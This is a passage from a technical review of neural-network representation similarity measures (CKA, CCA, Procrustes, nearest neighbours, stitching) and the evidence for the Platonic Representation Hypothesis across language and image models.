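Kornblith and colleagues disagree. They point out that training is sensitive to stretching, since gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points have similar large principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. CCA ignores how much activations vary along each direction, so it discards information that trained networks share. Two networks that match only in the directions where activations vary most can get the same CCA score as two that match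 only in the directions where they vary least.

Whether a comparison should ignore invertible linear maps depends on the claim. If "A has a feature for French" means that a weighted sum of A's units can separate French from other text, any such map preserves the feature, so CCA's invariance to these maps is appropriate. If the claim is that language is more prominent than topic in A, or that A represents two French sentences as more alike than a sentence and its translation, stretching some directions of the representation more than others can make it false.

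The perfect score for A and C is also much weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because a linear map and a shift can turn any three points that are not on one line into any other three such points. If we swapped the labels of the dog and the car in C, the CCA score would still be 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any measure that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation of full rank. They add that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than the training set has examples.

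Testing a linear map between two networks requires many more inputs than units, or a second set of inputs not used to fit the map. Even if X and Y contain unrelated random numbers, a linear fit from p units to the other network's units explains on average p/(n − 1) of the variance, where n is the number of inputs. This is 100% for two units and three inputs. For 1,000 units, it is about 50% with 2,000 inputs and about 1% with 100,000. Researchers also calibrate scores against chance by shuffling the inputs of one network.

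SVCCA, a variant of CCA, first reduces each representation to the principal components that explain most of its variance, usually 99%, and then applies CCA. This removes noisy directions with little variance. It also makes SVCCA less invariant than CCA, because stretching the space can change which components are kept.

### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes method allows only a rotation or reflection Q and measures what is left over after the best one:

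d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖

The minimum equals √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*), where ‖M‖\* is the sum of the singular values of M, so we can calculate it without a search. For A and C after centring, it is √(6.67 + 16.67 − 18.34), or 2.23. If we also scale both representations to size 1, the distance is 0.51, where 0 is a perfect match and 1.41 is the maximum.

Unlike the scores above, the Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality. If A is within 0.1 of B and B is within 0.1 of D, then A is within 0.2 of D. This limits how quickly similarity can decrease along a chain of networks, but anyone defining a class of "networks with A's structure" must still choose a maximum distance from A.

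One can also restrict the permitted maps. If Q may only reorder the units, the measure shows whether individual neurons match. This stricter comparison makes sense for layers with a privileged basis, such as ReLU layers. Klabunde and colleagues also describe versions of Procrustes and CKA that ignore only the changes a ReLU layer permits.

### Shared neighbours and shared trees

Mutual nearest neighbours is the measure behind the main results of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For each input i, it takes the k nearest neighbours in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the overlap:

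mNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour differs between A and C, but the dog and the car each have the cat as their nearest neighbour in both, so the score is 2/3. With only three inputs, random neighbours would agree half the time on average, so 2/3 is weak evidence of similarity.

Huh and colleagues chose this measure after CKA showed only a very weak trend towards alignment. They consider CKA too strict for their purpose, since it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. They also built an intermediate measure that applies CKA only to pairs that are neighbours in both models. As they reduced the number of neighbours, the trend towards alignment between vision and language models became clearer.

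The nearest-neighbour score compares relational structure (which inputs are neighbours) but not metric geometry (how far apart they are). Rotating, scaling or even bending the space doesn't change the score, as long as each input keeps the same nearest neighbours.

Topological measures take this abstraction further by comparing how a whole set of points is connected. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses a simple one. Imagine adding links between inputs in order of distance, shortest first, and keeping a link only if it joins two groups that were still separate. The n − 1 links that remain form a minimum spanning tree. If T_X and T_Y are the trees of the two networks, the score is

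|T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1)

In A, the tree consists of the links cat–dog and cat–car. In C, cat–car comes first and cat–dog second, but the tree is the same, so A and C score 1. The order and lengths of the links don't affect the score.

Some topological measures do not require the same inputs to correspond across networks. The Geometry Score, described by Klabunde and colleagues, compares how many holes the two clouds of activations have. If the names of the months form a ring in one network and compass directions form a ring in another, each ring has one hole, so they match. Such a match is useful for studying the shapes that networks learn, but it cannot support a claim that both networks have a feature for French.

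### Relative representations

The methods so far produce a score. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, instead proposed a new coordinate system that separately trained networks can share. They choose a set of inputs called anchors, a₁ to a_m, and describe every other input x by its cosine similarity to each of them:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_m)))

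Here h(x) is the network's activation vector for x. The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, so rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the space leaves r(x) unchanged. Shifting it changes r(x), and Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation in many networks to centre the activations.

The three-point example needs centring too, because the cat lies at the origin, where the angle is undefined. After centring, with the dog and the car as anchors, the cat's relative coordinates are (0.61, −0.88) in both A and B, because the method removes the rotation. In C they are (−0.54, −0.06), because it does not remove the stretch.

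Moschella and colleagues compared two collections of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, which come from different methods and different data. They used about 20,000 words that appear in both, and 300 random anchors. In the original coordinates, the two vectors for a word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, as expected when the axes are unrelated. In relative coordinates, which describe where a word lies relative to the anchors, the average was 0.86. The vector closest to a word's vector in the other collection nearly always belonged to the same word. But the sets of ten nearest neighbours overlapped much less, with an intersection of only 34 to 39% of their union.

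A French detector trained on A's relative coordinates can be used on B without retraining, provided the angles match. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) emphasises that the method depends on a known correspondence between the two sets of data, but the anchors need not be identical inputs. For reviews in two languages, Moschella and colleagues used pairs of corresponding reviews.

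### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general method.

1. Take A's layers up to layer ℓ, and B's layers after ℓ.
2. Join them with a simple map s, usually linear, that turns A's activations into inputs for B's upper layers.
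3. Freeze both networks, and train only s to make the combined network do B's task well.
4. Measure how much worse the combined network is than B on new data.

The difference is the stitching penalty. If L is the error on the task, it is

penalty = min L(B_upper ∘ s ∘ A_lower) − L(B)

where the minimum is over all permitted maps s, and ∘ means that the output of one part is the input of the next. To stitch A to C, s only has to multiply the first unit by four. The combined network then does exactly what C does, and the penalty is zero.

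The researcher sets the invariance by choosing which maps are allowed. If s may only rotate the space, the stitch from A to C will generally be imperfect. If s is too powerful, it can learn the task by itself, and the test is uninformative. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so their linear maps were not learning the whole task by themselves.

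Stitching also ignores whatever the upper network does not use. If we added 1,000 units with random activity to a layer, CKA would fall even though the layer would still contain all its original information. A stitch can give the new units a weight of zero. The two methods can differ just as much on real networks. Bansal and colleagues compared an image classifier trained on labelled pictures with one whose lower layers had learned from unlabelled pictures. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty was never above 3%.

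The stitching penalty can differ between the two directions. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give the example of a layer's input and output. The layer turns the input into the output, but if it loses information, no map can recover the input from the output. They conclude that functional similarity requires a good stitch in both directions. For feature claims, a successful stitch from A to B is at most evidence that A has the information B's upper layers need, not that B has everything A has.

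Even that conclusion may be too strong. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched a late layer of one small image network into a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suspect that the map gives the second network's upper layers different activations from the ones they normally receive, and that these happen to produce similar results.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) gave this suspicion strong support in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to name the colour of plain patches and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, training the map only on colour patches, with each colour standing for a digit. The combined network was 100% accurate, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task, although the patches contained no digits. Stitching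 also worked when they replaced the lower network with artificial activations, made by picking ten random points and scattering noise around each.

The stitching probably worked because the map only had to send each of ten clusters to a place where the upper layers give the right answer. In the colour-patch test, unlike in the usual procedure, the map learned from data on which the digit network could not do its own task. But Smith and colleagues also ran the usual procedure, on digits whose background colour always corresponded to the digit. Stitching succeeded again when they stitched a network that had learned to use colour into one that had learned to use shape. Similarly, a network that detects accented letters might stitch perfectly into one that detects French grammar.

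Two papers propose repairs. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends training the map to reproduce B's own activations instead of training it on the task, which prevents it from sending B's upper layers unfamiliar activations that happen to work. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the failure to ordinary stitching not accounting for which input changes each network is insensitive to, and reports that a version that does so substantially reduces the problem. Both repairs make stitching less purely functional, since the score no longer depends only on whether the combined network gives the right outputs.

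### The invariances side by side

All the measures in the table ignore the order of the units. Relative representations give coordinates instead of a score, so the last column describes their result in words.

| Measure | Ignores rotation and reflection | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores shifts | Ignores any invertible linear map | Result for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, with straight-line distances and Pearson correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.07 |
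| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.72 |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only after scaling to equal size | Only after centring | No | 0.51, where 0 is a match |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, with straight-line distances | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 |
| Relative representations, with cosines | Yes | Yes | Only after centring | No | The cat's coordinates differ |
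| Stitching, with a linear map and a shift | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No penalty |

Almudévar and Ortega propose putting several of these measures on one scale. They choose a family of maps, compute how much of the variance in each representation those maps can predict from the other, and take the lower of the two values. For A and C, the score is 25% if the map may only rotate or reflect, 76% if it may also scale the whole space, and 100% if it may be any linear map with a shift. A larger family can never give a lower score, because it contains every map in the smaller one.

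Almudévar and Ortega confirmed this order on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. In the fully connected networks among them, linear CKA and RSA closely followed the score for rotation plus scaling, with R² values of 0.94 and 0.91. These measures therefore approximate how well one representation predicts another under a rigid map. Almudévar and Ortega reject the idea of a universal measure and think it is useful to be able to choose which maps to allow. They did not test transformers, so it is unclear how closely the measures agree for language models.

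They also found that stitching nearly always worked when maps from one family could carry each representation onto the other almost perfectly. But stitching often worked even when the representations were quite different, because a task needs only part of what a layer contains. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) supports the first finding by proving that the alignment of two tables of similarities limits the error after stitching. A good match in geometry is therefore evidence that one network could use the other's activations, but not that the two networks compute their outputs in the same way.

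### The choice of inputs

A score describes two networks on a particular set of inputs. Suppose we test A and C with a cat, a car and a truck, and the truck lies at (0, 5) in both. The distances are now 3, 5 and 2 in each network, and every measure gives a perfect score, because the networks differ only along the first axis and none of these inputs varies along it.

Similarly, but on a much larger scale, two language models might arrange English news articles identically and French poems quite differently, and a test on English news alone would not show the difference. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high similarity on one set of inputs does not establish similarity in general, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences in how networks behave. Transferring a claim about French from one model to another requires test inputs that vary in language while other properties, such as topic,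 stay the same.

### Whole-space scores and single features

Most feature claims concern one direction, but these scores average over a whole layer. Suppose network A has 100 uncorrelated features of equal strength, and network B is identical except that it lacks the feature for French. With enough inputs, their linear CKA is √(99/100), or about 0.995. Almost any researcher would call these networks the same, even though a claim that the network has a French feature is true only of A.

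Conversely, two networks can match perfectly on one feature and still have a low CKA over the whole space. If A and B share only the French feature, their CKA is 1/100.

The problem is worse for weak features, because CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance. If a direction has a tenth of another's variance in both networks, it contributes only a hundredth as much to the numerator. A rare property such as a particular dialect could be missing from one network without any visible effect on the score. To find out whether B has a French feature, a researcher has to test for it directly. One option is to fit a map from A to B on other inputs, apply it to A's French direction, and check whether the result separates French from English in B.

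### How superposition distorts the scores

Superposition causes a further problem, because a layer with more features than units cannot keep all the feature directions perpendicular. In A, the direction for French might lie at 70 degrees to the direction for chemistry, which makes the representations of French texts and chemistry texts slightly similar. In B, French might overlap with cricket instead. The two networks would then have different tables of similarities even though they represent the same properties.

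Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out how large this effect is. They assume that n features with strengths z produce the activity of m units through a matrix P, so that the activation vector is Pz, with m smaller than n. The overlaps between features are the entries of G = PᵀP. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, then for many inputs both linear CKA and RSA with inner products approach

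Tr(G_A G_B) / √(Tr(G_A²) Tr(G_B²))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The feature strengths have dropped out of the formula, and the score depends only on how each network packs its features together.

If both networks pack their features randomly and independently, with normally distributed entries in P, the expected score is about m/(m + n + 1). Two networks that represent the same 1,000 features would score only 0.09 with 100 units each, and 0.33 with 500 units each. Simulations by Liu and colleagues closely matched their theory, and linear regression between the two sets of activations gave similarly low results.

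The distortion can even reverse a ranking. By the same calculation, two networks with 500 units each that share only half of their 1,000 features would score about 0.17, nearly twice the score of the 100-unit pair, which shares all 1,000. Liu and colleagues also found such reversals in their simulations. This matters for claims that larger networks are more alike, because larger networks may score higher simply because they compress their features less.

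In such cases, the information can still be present when the score is low. If only a few features are active at once and P meets certain conditions, compressed sensing theory guarantees that the features can be recovered from far fewer units than there are features. Liu and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could do this in practice. When they trained autoencoders with access to the true features, the agreement between two simulated networks rose to nearly 1. Autoencoders trained on the activations alone gave lower agreement, but still much higher than comparing the activations directly.

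For real networks, nobody knows the true features. Liu and colleagues compared layers of the image models DINO and CLIP, and in most cases one model's autoencoder latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. They consider this consistent with superposition. But they trained the autoencoders jointly, to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's as well as from its own, and gave them twice as many latents as the layers had units. Either choice could improve the predictions even without superposition.

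The size of the effect in real networks is also uncertain because the calculation assumes independent random packing. Two networks with the same architecture and data may pack their features in similar ways, which would raise their scores, and real features are often correlated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both points. They consider the standard measures suited to a different question rather than flawed, since the measures combine what a network represents with how it arranges it. In the terms used earlier, two networks may score low because their vehicles differ, even though their contents are the same. They recommend comparing recovered features instead of raw activations, but the result then also depends on whether the autoencoders have found the right features.

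## Whether independently trained networks share a representational geometry

Separately trained networks never have exactly the same geometry, so the practical questions are how much they share and whether they share more as they become more capable. Many experiments compare language models with image models. These take different kinds of input, so a match between them is hard to explain by the form of the data.

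### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its first test

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality, whatever their objective, data or modality (the kind of input, such as text or images). The formal argument for it assumes unlimited data and capacity, so for real networks the hypothesis predicts a trend, with more capable models matching each other more closely.

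In the original test, Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia through an image model and their captions through a language model. They computed the mutual-nearest-neighbours score, with ten neighbours per item, for every pair of layers and reported the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher.

The original evidence for convergence across modalities was an upward trend among low scores. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score was 0.135. The two models shared 1.35 of ten neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. On the same kind of data, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of up to 0.54 between image models and about 0.5 between two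 language models.

### Why larger models can score higher by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a network's width and depth can both raise its similarity scores with other networks, even those it has nothing in common with.

The effect of width is easiest to see with linear CKA. Suppose two unrelated networks each have d independent units of equal variance, and we record their activations on n inputs. In a finite sample, the covariance between a unit of one network and a unit of the other is almost never exactly zero. CKA adds up the squares of these covariances, so its expected value is roughly d/(n + d) instead of zero. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 for 768 units and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers these figures, but Gröger and colleagues found inflation from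 width in real networks too.

The mutual nearest-neighbour measure has a much lower baseline. For n items, two unrelated networks share on average k/(n − 1) of each item's k nearest neighbours, regardless of how wide the networks are. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 0.01.

The effect of depth comes from reporting the best pair of layers. A network with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 50. In a simulation where every layer contained only random numbers, the highest CKA was larger for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two. Since deeper networks are usually wider, the effects of depth and width tend to add up.

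### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score between an image model and a language model would be if the pairing of images and captions carried no information.

1. Compute the score exactly as it will appear in the results, for example as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. Call it s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each photograph gets a random one, with the same new order for every layer of the language model. Compute the highest score again.
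3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 200.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold τ. If the networks are unrelated, the real score exceeds τ at most 5% of the time.
5. Report max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0). A score at or below the threshold becomes zero, and a perfect score remains 1.

Calibration can reverse a ranking. If a wide network scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a narrow one scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.22. Shuffling also needs to come before choosing the best layers, because in the simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still gave inflated scores. The guarantee in step 4 assumes that the items are interchangeable, so data that come in groups, such as several photographs of one building, need a more restricted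 shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original test on 204 pairs of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a similarity score based on Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. However, a version of CKA that emphasises very close points showed no alignment after calibration, so the distances to those neighbours differed between models.

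They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge to "shared local neighborhood relationships". This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because if two networks have the same overall geometry, each input has the same neighbours in both, but having the same neighbours doesn't guarantee the same overall geometry.

These results concern a trend. A high calibrated score that does not increase with the networks' size would still support the structural reading.

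### What happens with millions of items

Koepke and colleagues questioned whether an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are really local. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbours can be quite unlike the item, and two models may agree on them because there are no closer alternatives. In a larger collection, the models could reasonably differ. An image model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the photograph's caption with one about the same make of car.

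The researchers kept the 1,024 original items as queries and looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, but identical representations would score 1 in a collection of any size.

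Pairs of models with the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall is not due only to a flaw in the measure.

A fixed number of neighbours becomes a stricter test as the collection grows. Ten items are about 1% of 1,024 but less than a millionth of 15 million. The ten texts nearest to a French recipe might be about any kind of food in a collection of a thousand, but might all be recipes for nearly the same dish in a collection of 15 million. To keep the level of detail the same, the number of neighbours has to grow in proportion to the collection. When Koepke and colleagues set it at 1% of the items, or 150,000 neighbours in the largest collection, the score remained stable. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories, and that the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is agreement at this coarse level.

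Koepke and colleagues also tested models on photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into classes such as breeds of dog, with detailed captions written by a language model. Agreement between image and language models was 83 to 92% of the agreement between image models on CKA, which gives most weight to the few directions with the most variance, but only 51 to 58% on RSA with rank correlation, which compares the order of all distances. Longer captions increased agreement up to about 100 to 250 words and then made little difference, so missing detail in the captions is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

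Within single classes, however, RSA reached 77 to 85% of the level for image models. This fits less well with the idea that text and image models share only coarse structure. They seem to arrange even similar photographs in partly the same way, although a photograph's nearest neighbours still differ between them.

### Stronger language models

The original trend also depends on the size of the collection. Koepke and colleagues found that, with a million items and ten neighbours, stronger language models no longer matched DINOv2 better than weaker ones did. The trend returned when they used 1% of the items as neighbours.

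They also repeated the original test on 1,024 items with 55 language models, including many newer ones. They fitted a line to the models from 2024 and checked whether it predicted the alignment of more capable models. For four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did, because alignment had levelled off. For two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction, HellaSwag and Wikitext, the trend partly continued.

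Herbst and colleagues replied that part of the problem was the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture. With 21 language models and the image model DINOv3, the correlation between alignment and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 on the Wikipedia data and 0.66 on DOCCI, a collection with detailed captions written by people. Calibration did not change the DOCCI correlation. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the captions to a tenth of their length, so length was not the main reason for the difference. Alignment did not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, which is plausible if the models mainly share knowledge about visible things.

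This is good evidence that the trend continued after the models of 2024. But Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result does not address the objection that the trend concerns only coarse structure.

### Data that are not paired one to one

The original test paired photographs and captions one to one. Outside such datasets, many captions fit one photograph, and many photographs fit one caption. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect with a dataset that has up to 12 generated images for each text, or 11 generated captions for each image. As they added images for the same texts, an image's nearest neighbours were increasingly other images of the same text, while a text's nearest neighbour was still a different text. The scores fell, even when the researchers counted any item from the right source as a match and when they used 1% of the items as neighbours.

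They treat this result as a weakness of the measure, because the score falls when one modality has more items than the other. A variant that adjusts the number of neighbours to the density of the items remained stable. The fall is therefore not evidence that the models' representations differ, but it means that scores from paired datasets may not carry over to ordinary data.

### Which items are related and how far apart they are

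*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that the two measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and compares only relational structure, while CKA is global and depends on metric geometry. Either difference could explain why the measures gave different results.

To separate the two, the study added a global measure of relational structure, the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. It used the same 1,024 items and 204 pairs of models, and calibrated the scores with 500 shuffles. All 204 pairs shared significantly more neighbours and tree links than expected by chance, and both scores generally rose with the models' capacity. Relational structure thus seems to converge globally as well as locally.

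Part of this agreement between the two measures follows from how they are defined. The minimum spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the tree's links are between nearest neighbours. The rank correlation of 0.968 between the two scores across the 204 pairs is therefore unsurprising. These results also do not show whether the trees would still match in a collection of a million items.

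The study then added a requirement on distances. It divided all distances in each network by a typical large distance, and gave each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two networks. (This τ is unrelated to the calibration threshold.) If the lengths are equal, the link counts fully. The smaller τ is, the less a link counts when they differ. The table shows the weight of a link that is 20% longer in one network, and the share of the original calibrated score that remained on average.

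| τ | Weight of a link that is 20% longer in one network | Neighbour score that remained | Spanning-tree score that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Almost 0 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A lower τ always reduces the weights unless the distances match exactly, so the scores fell partly by definition. Larger models' advantage also shrank as the requirement became stricter, which is more informative. Local and global scores fell at almost the same rate, so the contrast between relations and distances mattered more than the contrast between local and global. The same pattern appeared with a different distance measure and in a comparison of video with text.

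The figures for τ = 1 would be consistent with lengths that typically differ by very roughly 15 to 20%. Whether that counts as the same metric geometry depends on the purpose. The agreement is also weaker than it sounds, because neighbours in high-dimensional spaces tend to lie at similar distances anyway.

### Why text and images match only in part

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) presents a theorem giving conditions under which networks for different modalities would learn the same geometry. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is trained to give similar vectors to the two inputs in a related pair. An additional training term prevents it from giving every input the same vector.

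Suppose there is a fixed set of scenes, every photograph or caption determines its scene exactly, and any two scenes are connected as often by the image pairs as by the text pairs. The optimisation problem is then the same for both networks, except that photographs stand for the scenes in one and captions in the other. If that problem has only one solution, apart from rotations and reflections, the two networks' representations can differ only by rotations and reflections.

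The theorem also helps explain why the representations of real networks do not fully match. Two crops of one photograph share its lighting and viewpoint as well as its scene, while two separate photographs of the scene share only the scene. A network trained on crops may therefore use some dimensions for lighting and viewpoint, and no rotation can match those dimensions with anything in a text network. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-word prediction has a similar problem, since the beginning and continuation of a document share its style as well as its subject.

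They tested this by training text models on captions and other text accompanying web images. A model trained on pairs of texts about the same scene matched DINOv2 about as well after 21.6 million training samples as a next-word predictor did after 900 million. Their best text model, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184 on the original test, while the language model Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.154. The training objective can therefore matter more than size. But 0.184 is still far below the scores for pairs of models with the same modality. Real captions also leave out much of what is in a photograph, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

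Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point to two further causes: the different biases of architectures and training procedures, and noise from limited data. They found that more frequent words match better across language models and text embedding models. A comparison that uses common words may therefore overstate how well two networks match on rare ones.

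### Language models compared with each other

Researchers mostly want to transfer feature claims between networks with the same modality, where the evidence for shared metric geometry is much better. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared the angles between these directions across models, using a version of CKA whose expected value is zero for unrelated data, so width alone cannot explain a high score.

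Language models from different families can have very similar geometries. In late layers, their average similarity was 0.78, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. Ordinary activations gave 0.76. Some of this similarity comes from the vectors that the models use to compute each word's final score, which gave 0.64 on their own. Within families, similarity rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

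Murphy and Brostow also tested whether a rotation is enough to translate between models. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words, used it to carry the directions for 300 other words into another model, and added these directions to that model's activations. The resulting changes in the probabilities of other words resembled those caused by the model's own directions, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in middle layers. The best linear map, which can also stretch the space, reached 0.85. Between language models and image classifiers trained without text, the rotated directions had only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.

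Language models can have similar representational geometries even if they have no language in common. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used translated sentences to align the geometries of models trained separately on different languages. When the researchers rotated an activation from an English model and put it into a German one, the German model usually completed a sentence about a capital city with the answer that fitted the English input. The geometries matched more closely for related languages and for models with more data or more parameters.

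### Translating embeddings without paired texts

All of these comparisons use known pairs, such as a photograph and its caption or the same word in two models. Embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, allow a stricter test. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether one can translate between two such models without any known pairs. They call the conjecture that this is possible the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is narrower than the original hypothesis in that it covers only networks with the same objective and modality.

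The vec2vec method trains a small network to convert vectors from either of two models into a shared space, and from there into the other model's space.

- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable from real ones to a second network that tries to tell them apart.
- A vector translated there and back should return to where it started.
- A vector converted into the shared space and back into its own should also be unchanged.
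- Translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. They then translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 vectors in the other model belonged to the same passage. It did in 82 to 100% of cases, depending on the models. This proves little for six of the 20 combinations, which all involved models built on the same network, BERT, because the untranslated vectors already matched at least 99% of the time. For the other 14, untranslated vectors matched no more often than chance, but translated vectors still matched 82 to 100% of the time.

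Real embedding spaces are apparently irregular enough for a method to find the right assignment from their shape alone, which is not possible for the square with four concepts at its corners.

One limit of the method is that both sets of training passages came from the same collection, so the two models had similar topics to represent. On medical records, which differ greatly from that collection, the share of correct matches ranged from 1% to 100%. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

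*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) describes a much simpler method that works as well as vec2vec or better on the original data. The method groups each model's vectors into about 20 clusters and matches the clusters by their similarities to one another. It uses the matched clusters to guess which vectors correspond, then fits a rotation and refines it repeatedly. The final map is an average of several rotations, so it is only approximately a rotation. The method found the right passage in 96 to 100% of cases and no longer failed on the pairs of models that had been hardest for vec2vec. One pair needed more clusters, and even then the method occasionally settled on a worse solution.

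The translated vectors were still not very close to their targets, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.71, or angles of about 45 to 60 degrees. Dar notes that these figures understate the similarity of the original vectors, because the method first subtracts each model's average vector. But they show that a map can identify the right passage among thousands without reproducing the exact position of its vector.

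### How many systems a structural claim covers

On the structural reading, the number of systems that a claim about A covers depends on what "structure" means.

| What "same structure" requires | Networks that meet it | What one can expect to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal distances | Rotated copies of A, but no separately trained network in these studies | Every direction, by calculation |
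| Similar distances | Many language models, even from different families | Many directions, approximately |
| The same few neighbours among millions of items | Pairs with the same modality, in part | Some fine distinctions within a category |
| The same broad neighbourhoods | Language models and image models, in part | Broad categories |

Someone who takes a claim about a feature to refer to any system with the same representational structure can define "same" strictly, which covers few networks, or loosely, which covers many but supports weaker claims. If two networks share only broad neighbourhoods, a claim about a feature for cars in general might carry over from one to the other, but a claim about a feature for a particular make of car might not.

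Defining shared geometry by neighbours instead of distances also weakens its connection to feature directions. Bending a space can keep the same points as neighbours without keeping straight lines straight. Matching neighbours can therefore show that B also groups French texts together, but not that one direction in B separates them from English texts. The rotations that Murphy and Brostow found are better evidence for claims about directions, at least between language models.

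Even a close match may not include the feature in question. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions, out of at least 1,536 in the language models, largely accounted for the match between language and image models, so a French direction could lie outside the shared part. This is clearer with the separately trained English and German models. Their geometries match on translated sentences because the sentences have the same meanings, but representing whether a text is French would be of little use to either model. A researcher who found such a match between A and an English-only model could reasonably expect the two to share a representation of capital cities, but not a French feature.

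## Whether a feature belongs to the network or to the method that finds it

When we ask how far a French feature extends beyond network A, we assume that A has one. The usual evidence is a latent in a single sparse autoencoder. On the tool-relative reading, a claim about the feature is about both the network and the autoencoder's size, seed and training text. Another autoencoder could produce a different list of features for the same network, and neither list would be wrong.

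One can test this reading by changing the analysis while keeping the network fixed. If the French latent appears in every analysis, the analyst's choices do not explain it. If it appears in only some of them, a claim that mentions only the network is incomplete, because the result also depends on the method.

### Seeds and dictionary sizes

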